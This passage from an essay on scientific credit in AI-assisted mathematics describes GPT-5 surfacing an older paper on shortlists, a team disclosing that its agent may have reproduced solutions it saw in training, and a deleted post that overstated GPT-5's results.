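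Bubeck and colleagues give an example from mathematics, a theorem about shortlists that Nikita Zhivotovskiy and four colleagues had proved. Suppose every option has a score on each of d criteria, and for every option the shortlist must contain one that scores at least 1/32 as much on every criterion. If the set of possible scores is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes, a shortlist of 2^(8d) options is always enough. Zhivotovskiy's group had used the theorem to estimate probability distributions. When asked for similar results, GPT-5 pointed to a 2000 paper by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis on choosing between options when there are several goals.

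The older proof turned out to contain a closely related result, though the connection looked like a mistake at first. The older result allowed much more accurate shortlists and did not need convexity, but its shortlists grew with the range of the scores, unlike those in the new theorem. Zhivotovskiy's group then extended its own theorem to more accurate shortlists, the case the older paper had studied. Finding the precedent late did little harm, and the group could see from the comparison exactly what it had added.

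A team should also say when it found the earlier work and what it had read before. Readers need this to judge how far the two results confirm each other, and the team is often the only source for it. AI makes such statements harder to support. Feng and colleagues classed three of their agent's solutions as independent rediscoveries after checking its reasoning logs for signs of copying. They acknowledged that the agent might still have absorbed the solutions in training, called this "subconscious plagiarism", and claimed no novelty for them. According to their logs, they had the answer to one of the three, problem 397, before another AI-assisted group did, but they gave up any claim to priority. The problem later turned out to be a variant of one from a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team.

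If the precedent turns up only after publication, the correction should appear wherever people will see the original claim. Feng and colleagues sent their findings to Bloom so that the website could show which problems already had solutions. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, first announced the results of GPT-5's searches in a post saying that the model had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, and later deleted it. If he had left the post up with a correction, readers would have learned that the solutions came from earlier papers.
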